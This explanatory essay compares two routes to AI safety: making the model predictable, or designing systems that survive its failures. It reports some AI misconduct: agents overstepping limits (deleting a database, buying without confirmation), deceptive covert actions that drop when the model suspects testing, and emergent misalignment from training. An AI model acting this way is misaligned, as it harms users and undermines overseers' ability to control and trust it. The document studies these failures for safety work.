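# Making AI Predictable or Making Systems That Survive Its Failures: A Debate in Safety Engineering

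## What do the two approaches ask engineers to do?

Predictability and tolerance are two approaches to building a safe system that includes an AI model. Engineers who take the predictability approach work on the model itself, so that people can foresee what it will do and rely on it. Those who take the tolerance approach assume that the model will sometimes go wrong whatever anyone does to it, so they design the rest of the system to keep the damage small and let staff repair it. Both ideas come from earlier work on aircraft, nuclear plants and computers, and from an argument about public policy that began in the 1970s.

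The AI models in question are mostly large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Nobody writes their rules of behaviour line by line, so even the developers cannot tell from the code what a model will do with a new input. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. An agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment, often over many steps. Its mistakes can do far more harm than a badly written paragraph. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from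 its user.

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of its 10,000 refund requests a day. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's policy, and pays or refuses. An error rate of one in a hundred would mean 100 wrong decisions a day, while one in a million would mean about one every 100 days.

A team that took the predictability approach would work on the model. It would gather past requests with known right answers and train the model further on them. It would run each test request many times, reword it, and check whether the decision changed. It would identify the kinds of request the agent gets wrong, such as those involving gift cards or orders split over two parcels, and either fix the weakness with more training or stop giving the agent those requests. It would also have the model attach a confidence level to every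 decision, and check that decisions marked 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten. The team would put the agent into use once it could predict how often the agent would make mistakes and on which kinds of request.

A team that took the tolerance approach could start with a mediocre model. The team would first restrict the agent to proposing refunds instead of paying them. A short conventional program would check that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. A daily limit would cap the total. Payments would wait a few hours so that staff could cancel a bad batch, and a log would let them find every customer affected. Someone would be able to switch all requests back to human staff, and would have practised doing so.

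### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers have a standard vocabulary for failures and their causes, which dates back to a 1980 committee. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest statement of it. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

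Suppose training has left the refund agent's model with a tendency to read the date 03/04 as 4 March, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. That tendency is the fault. On 20 April a customer writes that a parcel came on 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the agent calculates that 47 days have passed instead of 17, which is the error. The failure occurs when the shop refuses a refund that it owes. If a second program takes the delivery date from the courier's record and corrects the figure, there is an error but no failure, and the customer never notices.

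Much of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from where engineers draw the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A wrong decision by the model is therefore a failure to the people who built it, but one more fault to deal with for the people who run the refund desk.

The same paper sorts the means of making a system dependable into four.

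| Means | Aim | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Fault prevention | Keep faults from getting in | Clean training examples; a refund policy without contradictions |
| Fault removal | Find faults and correct them | Tests on past requests, then retraining on the ones the agent got wrong |
| Fault tolerance | Avoid failures although faults remain | A program that checks each proposed refund before money moves |
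| Fault forecasting | Estimate how many faults remain, how often they will show and what they will cost | A figure for next month's wrong refunds |

The paper groups prevention and removal as fault avoidance, which means trying to build a system without faults, and tolerance and forecasting as fault acceptance, which means living with a system that has them. The predictability approach roughly matches fault avoidance, and the tolerance approach roughly matches fault acceptance. The match is loose because forecasting belongs to fault acceptance, but engineers who want a predictable model especially want good forecasts.

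Avižienis and colleagues hold that the four methods work well only in combination, because people carry out each one imperfectly. Prevention misses some faults, so engineers also need removal. Removal misses some too and occasionally adds new ones, so engineers need to forecast the faults that remain. Users still depend on the system despite those faults, so it needs fault tolerance. The tolerance mechanisms have faults of their own, so engineers need to apply removal and forecasting to them as well.

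### Four senses of "predictable"

People who ask for predictable AI may be asking for any of four properties:

- Repeatable: the agent gives the same result when the same task runs again.
- Forecastable: somebody can tell beforehand which tasks will go well and which badly.
- Bounded in its worst effects: even the worst mistake does no more than a known amount of harm.
- Aware of its own limits: the confidence that the agent reports matches how often it is right, and is lower where it is likely to fail.

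Rabanser and colleagues measure the first, third and fourth senses separately, under the names consistency, safety and predictability. They add robustness, which is roughly repeatability when the wording of a request or the format of the data changes a little. The fullest treatment of the second sense is *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. They differ in where they do badly. One gets worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog thickens, so a simple curve with a single variable can predict how either will do on a given trip. Predicting the performance of two others requires both variables. The last two follow no pattern that simple formulas capture. Although a table of averages would rank all six as equal, a passenger can choose to use the first car only on straight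 roads but has no such policy for the last two.

Forecasting in this sense means predicting the outcome, and does not require foreseeing each step. A company that has a model write a marketing speech may want the text to surprise people but still want to know in advance that it will contain nothing offensive.

A system can have any one of the four properties and lack others. With the randomness switched off, an agent might decide identical requests identically but change its decision when a customer adds "please", which makes it repeatable but very hard to forecast. An agent that wrongly refuses every gift-card request is easy to forecast, but it is badly calibrated if it reports 99 per cent confidence each time. One that reports 70 per cent confidence on everything, and is right 70 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help staff find the day's 3,000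 wrong decisions. An agent that can hand out only ten-dollar vouchers may be erratic in every way, but no single voucher will hurt the shop much.

Two agents at the shop might each make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions a day. If all of one agent's mistakes involve gift cards, staff can take over the gift cards. But staff would have to check all 10,000 of the other agent's decisions if its mistakes are random and it gives no sign of doubt. In the voucher case, a limit outside the model bounds the harm. Engineers can try to bound harm by training the model or by restricting what it can reach, so the two approaches compete directly on this one property.

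### Reliability and safety

In the 2004 vocabulary, reliability is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that people often mistakenly treat reliability as a stand-in for safety. Her example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while polluting the land around it. She also cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. She argues that it makes no sense to call software safe without considering what it controls.

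*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the reverse case, a train that stops when something breaks, leaving its passengers late but unharmed. Because being stopped is a safe state for the train, the paper distinguishes safe failures from unsafe ones, and it calls steering a system towards the safe kind "failure management". An airliner in flight has no such safe state, but the refund desk does, since the agent can stop and leave its requests in a queue for staff.

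Because the two properties can conflict, a demand for "more reliable AI" leaves open how to balance them. An agent that stops at every doubt is safe but nearly useless, while one that never stops may serve almost every customer well and then wrongly pay out a huge sum. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does in one per cent of cases if it behaves well in the other 99.

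### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set the terms of the wider debate. In a letter headed *Trial Without Error* (1979), days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attacked the idea that nobody should try a new technology without a guarantee against mistakes. People learn from error, he wrote, and the dangers they can imagine are endless compared with those that have occurred. A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need when something unexpected happens.

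His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a theory with two strategies. Anticipation is the attempt to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers after they have appeared and "learning to bounce back" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*). *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review by Short (1990), sets out three premises behind the case for resilience. The first is that certainty is never available. The second is that the same acts and objects carry both safety and harm, so a measure against one danger tends to create another. The third is that a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail, because otherwise it cannot adapt.

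Wildavsky thought anticipation was right when people can both predict what is coming and know what to do about it. If only one of these conditions held, he still leaned towards resilience, because a precaution based on partial knowledge may do more harm than good. *Risk and Safety*, a later article he wrote with his son Adam, lists the knowledge anticipation requires: what the harm will be, how probable it is, and a remedy that does not make things worse. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had already made an exception for disasters. Where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

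Duplicate refunds meet both of his conditions because any shop knows that they will happen and how to stop them. The shop can't yet know either of these things about a trick that no customer has invented.

Short found the theory too sweeping. Many hazards were discovered only because governments funded science and monitoring, which are forms of anticipation and contributed a lot to gains in public health. He also objected that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without asking who gets which. This second objection applies well to AI. If the shop learns from its agent's mistakes, the shop benefits, but the customers whom the agent wrongly refused bear the harm.

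Wildavsky's terms, anticipation and resilience, do not correspond exactly to the two engineering approaches, and writers who borrow them sometimes miss this. A cap on refunds belongs to the tolerance approach, but somebody had to anticipate overpayment to install it. Only the part of tolerance that deals with surprises, such as staff who can improvise and money in reserve, is resilience in his sense.

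### How much to trust the component

Bloomfield and Rushby draw the corresponding contrast for AI in terms of assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. In aircraft and similar systems, engineers put fault avoidance first, fault tolerance second (mostly for hardware that breaks) and resilience last. They can do this because they understand almost completely how the system works. Nobody understands a trained model that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby judge that fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for AI. Under their "dependability" perspective, engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that they can assure by conventional means. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers try to assure the component itself through careful training, built-in restrictions and automated examination.

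A defender of the second perspective can question whether people must understand how a system works inside before they can rely on it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also gives up on full verification. It proposes predicting from the outside, case by case, where a system will succeed, and using it only in those cases. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether such predictions can ever be good enough for rare and serious failures.

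Most engineers combine the approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of how much a safety argument relies on, or takes "credit" for, the quality of the AI. They expect real systems to fall between the ends because a guard may need AI of its own. For example, a simple program can compare two sums of money, but it cannot tell whether a customer's photograph shows a cracked plate. People who look beyond the component also disagree among themselves. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) reports that Leveson wants the design to ensure safety. Many resilience engineers see things differently.

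The dispute is over where effort and trust should go. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. They add that it can be measured: the fewer means a system has of surviving a component's failures, the more it trusts that component, even if nobody decided that it should. A shop that lets its agent pay customers directly and without limit trusts the agent completely.

If the agent makes 100 wrong payments a day and each costs the shop $50, the shop loses $5,000 a day. Retraining the agent to make only ten mistakes a day would cut the loss to $500, and so would adding a check that stops nine wrong payments in ten. The average loss is the same, but with retraining the shop relies on tests of a model that nobody can read, while with the check it relies on a page of code that anyone on the team can read, and on the programmer having thought of the right mistakes.

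## How predictable are today's AI models and agents?

AI agents complete far more tasks than they did in 2024, and they have become better at estimating how often they succeed. But they still often succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next, and many are poor at identifying which of their own results are wrong. The fullest evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

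### How the researchers measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known right answers. GAIA supplied 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and then changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including wrong answers in the key.

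Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded each request in five ways that imitate how people type, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". They also changed date formats and field names in the data, and gave each call to an outside tool a one-in-five chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

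From these runs they calculated 12 metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs end in the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much of the agent's accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability (3) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
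| Safety (2) | How often the agent keeps to the rules (compliance), and how mild the harm is when it breaks them |

The three predictability metrics all compare an agent's confidence in its tasks with whether it succeeded. To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by the agent's confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of successes, and subtract the average gap from 1. For discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. On a failed task, an agent loses 0.81 if it was 90 per cent confident and 0.36 if it was 60 per cent confident.

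An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Its overall score is the average over all tasks.

| Share of runs that succeed | Calculation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1.0 − 1)² | 0 |
| 80% | (1.6 − 1)² | 0.36 |
| 100% | (2.0 − 1)² | 1 |

A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, because the result never changes. Two refund agents that are both right 80 per cent of the time can therefore score very differently. An agent that handles the same 80 per cent of requests correctly on every run and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent that has an 80 per cent chance of handling each request correctly scores 0.36.

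According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, scores in the first public version were different because the original formula overestimated the spread between runs, giving any task with mixed results a score of zero. The team corrected the mistake after four readers spotted it.

### What improved in 24 months

Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models give these scores for the customer service tasks:

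| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Calibration and compliance improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in almost two thirds of its tasks, while the newest models did so in only a few per cent. Their most common violation is still charging or refunding the wrong amount, the mistake the online shop would most like to rule out.

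Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved less evenly. Among Google's small models, it fell on GAIA from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79. The newer model's confidence is a fairly accurate guide to how often it succeeds on these tasks, but is almost useless for picking out the failures. A shop could use such an agent's confidence to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but not to decide which refunds staff should check.

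Consistency barely changed on τ-bench, and on GAIA it varies widely even among the newest models. Princeton's GAIA page lists consistency scores of 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. Each question with mixed results can lower the total by at most one point, so GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on at least 40 per cent of the questions.

The agents' methods vary from run to run, as do their results. They tend to use the same kinds of action but in a different order, and the cost of a run can vary a lot, especially on GAIA. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to solve a task, which increases the variation between runs.

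The researchers were surprised that most agents coped well with technical faults but several lost accuracy when someone merely reworded the request. On GAIA, rewording made Gemini 2.5 Flash lose 31 per cent of its accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash lose 12 per cent. But the fault test may have been too easy. In the team's published pseudocode, the test program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 per cent chance of success. An error would then reach the agent in only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

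### Is the progress really small?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. This conclusion fits their results on GAIA better than those on τ-bench. On τ-bench, their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, more than halving its distance from a perfect score. Most of that gain came from better confidence ratings.

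The consistency formula also does not capture some progress, because it counts repeated failure as consistency. Much of Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.76 came from repeatedly failing the same tasks, whereas most of GPT-5.5's 0.83 came from repeatedly succeeding at the same tasks. A customer would notice that difference even though the scores are close. A fairer summary is that agents have become much more useful but not much more repeatable.

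The objection that reliability will improve on its own as models become more capable is strong for tasks that agents have nearly mastered but weak for the harder work that companies are now starting to give them. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. Under the consistency formula, an agent with 99 per cent accuracy must score at least 0.96 on consistency, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. An agent with 80 per cent accuracy can score anything from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how it will behave.

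Another objection is that people do not always want these properties. Someone who asks for party ideas would be disappointed to get the same list every time. The researchers agree, and advise users to weight the metrics according to the job or leave some out.

They also list limits to their evidence. They tested only two kinds of work and used a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. They chose the metrics themselves and could reasonably have chosen others. They did not test attacks by people who want the agent to fail. The number of tasks was also small. In a set of 26, a single task changes the score by almost four percentage points.

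Tests of agents can also go wrong in unexpected ways. When Princeton's team audited its GAIA software, it found that agents could get the answers through a file in their working directory or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked these routes before the final runs.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same text every time.

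In practice it often does not. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it and still saw results change from run to run. (Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, do not offer the setting, so some of their variation comes from deliberate randomness.)

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

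A provider's servers process requests from many customers together in batches. The batch size can change the order of the additions, and with it the last digits of each score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) identifies varying batch size as the main reason models vary at temperature zero. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. The shop's agent might therefore grant or refuse a refund depending on how busy the provider's servers are.

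Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this makes it somewhat slower. Staff investigating a wrong refund could then replay the run exactly, and two customers who sent identical requests would get identical decisions.

Making a model's output repeatable would not let anyone foresee the decisions that rounding can change, because a small change of wording will probably change them too. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of deciding each of 1,000 different requests correctly. If engineers fix the randomness, it will still get about 200 of them wrong. They will be the same 200 on every run, but nobody can tell which they are without running them. The agent's consistency score would rise from 0.36 to 1 even though the service had not improved.

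### Steady mistakes and erratic ones

For an engineer who wants to correct an agent's mistakes, it matters a great deal whether they recur or come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the proportions. They split a model's error into two parts with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variance.

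For example, a refund agent misread a delivery date and calculated 47 days since delivery instead of 17.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 47 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 17 and 47 equally often | 225 | 225 | 450 | 0.5 |
| 7 and 27 equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software bugs as an agent, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In most experiments they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions they applied the same split to the probabilities a model gave each option, and three versions of the formula gave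 similar results.

Their clearest finding is that errors become more incoherent the longer a model reasons or the more actions it takes. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, they split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate as the rest.

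This does not prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers. A model might write more because it has already gone wrong or does not clearly favour one option. Another of their experiments suggests this, because when they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An engineer could therefore treat an unusually long run as a warning sign, but would gain nothing by forcing the agent to be brief.

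Scale had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

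Some of the rise in incoherence with scale may come from the measure itself. If a model passes a pass-or-fail task with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that passes 80 per cent of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.8, and one that passes 99 per cent of the time has 0.99. A model that almost always succeeds at a task can only fail at it erratically, so high incoherence in a capable model can be a by-product of its success. The finding about long reasoning is less open to this criticism, because models were less accurate on the questions that took longest, and by this arithmetic lower accuracy should have made their errors less incoherent.

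Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), or 1 minus four times the variance, so Rabanser and colleagues measure how much results vary. Hägele and colleagues also use variance, but they measure what share of the error it accounts for.

All the commercial models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors. Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models on GAIA. Some became less consistent as the questions got harder, while others became more consistent, probably because they failed the hardest questions every time.

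Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note, however, that their tasks had clear and correct targets. If developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, bias could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable, because it would get better at pursuing the wrong thing. Some agents have already worked coherently to get around their limits, as a later section describes.

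A simple way to reduce erratic errors is to run the model several times and average the results. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as expected from theory. In the second row of the table above, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 225 to 25 and the total error from 450 to 250. More runs could not bring the total error below 225, the part due to bias. Averaging would not help an agent that always answers 47, because its answers do not vary.

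The remedy also requires being able to discard the extra runs. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical when an agent acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. A shop can run its agent nine times on the same refund request if the agent only proposes refunds, but not if it pays them directly, because the first run may already send the money.

### When a new version behaves differently

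All these measurements describe specific model versions, which developers replace every few months. A new version can be better on average and still behave worse in a situation the previous version handled well.

Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, describes one such case in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on Toloka's own agent tasks, although the tasks, tools and visible settings were identical. Toloka ran the two models at different times and could not see what else OpenAI might have changed on its servers, so it does not claim that the model alone caused the lower score. Similarly, if the shop's agent started refusing more refunds after an update, its staff could measure the change but might never learn the cause.

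Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests at regular intervals, because the data and tools around an agent change even when the model does not. The shop would rerun its past refund requests, several times each and in several wordings, before accepting a new version. This can reveal a fall in accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent, but detecting a mistake that occurs once in a million requests would take far more runs than any shop is likely to pay for.

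## Can a model be made predictable enough to rely on?

Developers can make a model's behaviour much easier to predict, but none of their methods yet lets them confidently rule out rare and serious failures. They train the model on written rules, build tools that predict which tasks it will fail, extrapolate from small tests to rare behaviour, and try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within limits.

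### The case for working on the model

A guard stops only the kinds of mistake its designer foresaw. The program at the refund desk compares each proposed refund with the price paid. It would not catch the agent telling a customer that a faulty heater was safe to keep using, because nobody expected a refund agent to give safety advice. Training can help in such cases, because a model that has learned to be careful about physical danger may also be careful with questions nobody anticipated.

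In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They trace most foreseeable harm from AI to models with bad values, too little knowledge of themselves or their situation, or too little wisdom to act well on the knowledge they have. If they are right, a team that works only on the systems around a model does not address the main source of harm.

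A predictable model also makes the other layers simpler. An agent that makes mistakes only on gift cards needs one extra rule, while one that can make them anywhere needs checks on dates, amounts, identities and much else. Every check sometimes stops a good refund. Ten independent checks that each stop 1 per cent of good refunds would together stop almost 10 per cent of them, or over 900 requests a day.

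When a developer trains a weakness out of a model, the next version brings the fix to thousands of businesses, including small ones with no engineers to build safeguards. A check that one business writes for itself protects only that business. However, a new version can also bring new weaknesses to all its users at once.

People who favour making AI predictable can agree with Leveson that whether software is safe depends on what it controls, and still want a component whose behaviour the designers of the larger system can foresee.

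### Written rules and trained judgement

The most direct method is to describe the desired behaviour in a document and train the model to follow it. In a common form of this training, the model answers many sample requests, a grader (often another model) scores each answer against the document, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If this works, the behaviour is built into the model, so customers do not have to supply the rules.

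Whoever writes such a document has to decide how much to rely on fixed rules and how much on the model's judgement. Suppose the refund agent has a rule never to pay more than 30 days after delivery. Anyone can foresee what it will do and spot a violation. But it will also refuse a customer who spent those 30 days in hospital. An agent that uses judgement would probably pay her. It might also pay a customer who invents a stay in hospital, and the shop could not easily tell in advance which stories would get a refund.

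Askell and colleagues set out the same trade-off. Rules are transparent, do not depend on the follower's good sense, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they do not cover every situation and can do harm when a model applies them rigidly. Judgement adapts to new cases but is harder to predict and evaluate. The constitution generally favours judgement, and reserves firm rules for cases where errors would have severe consequences, where the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. A few "hard constraints" therefore hold whatever arguments a user offers. Mistaken refunds would seldom be serious enough to meet the first condition, but a shop might well want a firm rule under the third, because customers can learn which stories get them a refund.

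Anthropic also prefers judgement because of how training generalises. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. The model might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, which could affect its behaviour elsewhere.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. This effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's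 intentions as well as about code. This is a problem for attempts to make a model predictable one correction at a time, because each correction may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

OpenAI puts more weight on an order of precedence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells models to follow a chain of command, in which the company's own rules outrank the instructions of the business that builds a product, and those outrank the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), describes the chain of command as deontological, meaning that it rests on duties rather than on weighing outcomes. The shop can tell from the chain of command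 that its 30-day limit overrides a customer's plea. It is harder to tell whether "30 days" should include a week when the courier lost the parcel, because a ranking of instructions does not settle what each one means.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct also takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task, according to Sizov (2026), in *Microsoft Orders Its AI Models Not to Hack Systems or Deceive People* (in Ukrainian). Its absolute limits rule out help with cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and it forbids models to use deception or collusion to escape human control. The 37-page draft should guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

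Microsoft's rule that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules matters more to everyday engineering. If the refund agent lacks permission to open an order, it should hand the request back to staff and not look for a colleague's password. The agent finishes fewer tasks this way, but its failures are easier to foresee and handle. If it met such an obstacle in 3 per cent of cases, staff would receive 300 extra requests a day, but they would know why. Microsoft published the draft before training any model on it, so nobody knows how well models will keep to the rule.

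The three documents differ less than their general principles suggest. Anthropic's has absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI's and Microsoft's inevitably leave a lot to interpretation. Law professor Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, says that many parts of Anthropic's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that its definitions, worked examples and ranked priorities still give concrete guidance.

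Training of this kind can change behaviour a great deal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to recall and reason about a short set of written principles against deception before acting. In tests unlike those in its training, its rate of covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The tests were designed to provoke such actions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often they would occur in ordinary work.

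The same experiment shows the method's main weakness, which is that part of the improvement may disappear in real use. The model's reasoning often included a remark that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that it behaved better in those cases. Askell and colleagues and OpenAI both acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. Customers can learn from a written specification what the developer intends, but they need other evidence to know how far the model complies.

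### Predicting from outside where a model will fail

Another way to gain predictability is to learn where the model fails, without changing the model itself. Engineers collect its results on many past tasks and use them to train a second, usually much simpler program, called an assessor, to estimate whether the model will succeed at a new task. An assessor could be useful even if the model cannot detect its own errors, as is the case with many current models.

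*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives this aim a mathematical form. The unpredictability of a system is the error that remains when the best available predictor, within a given computing budget, forecasts its results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a certain task 70 per cent of the time, purely at random. The best forecast is 0.7. It misses by 0.3 when the agent succeeds and by 0.7 when it fails, so the average squared error is

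0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

No amount of data or computing power can reduce this figure, because the randomness is in the agent. Any error above it comes from the predictor, and better methods might reduce it.

Predictability is not enough on its own, since an agent that always fails is perfectly predictable. The paper therefore recommends looking for the best available balance between predictability and correct results. One way to measure this balance is to have the assessor reject the tasks it rates as riskiest, then plot the agent's accuracy on the remaining tasks against the share rejected. With a good assessor, rejecting a few tasks raises accuracy a lot.

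*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest attempt to build such a predictor. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions. Most rate how much a question demands of one ability or area of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, natural science or understanding other people's minds. A few rate features that make any question harder, including its length and how unusual it is. A language model used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and trained an assessor to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether each model would answer it correctly.

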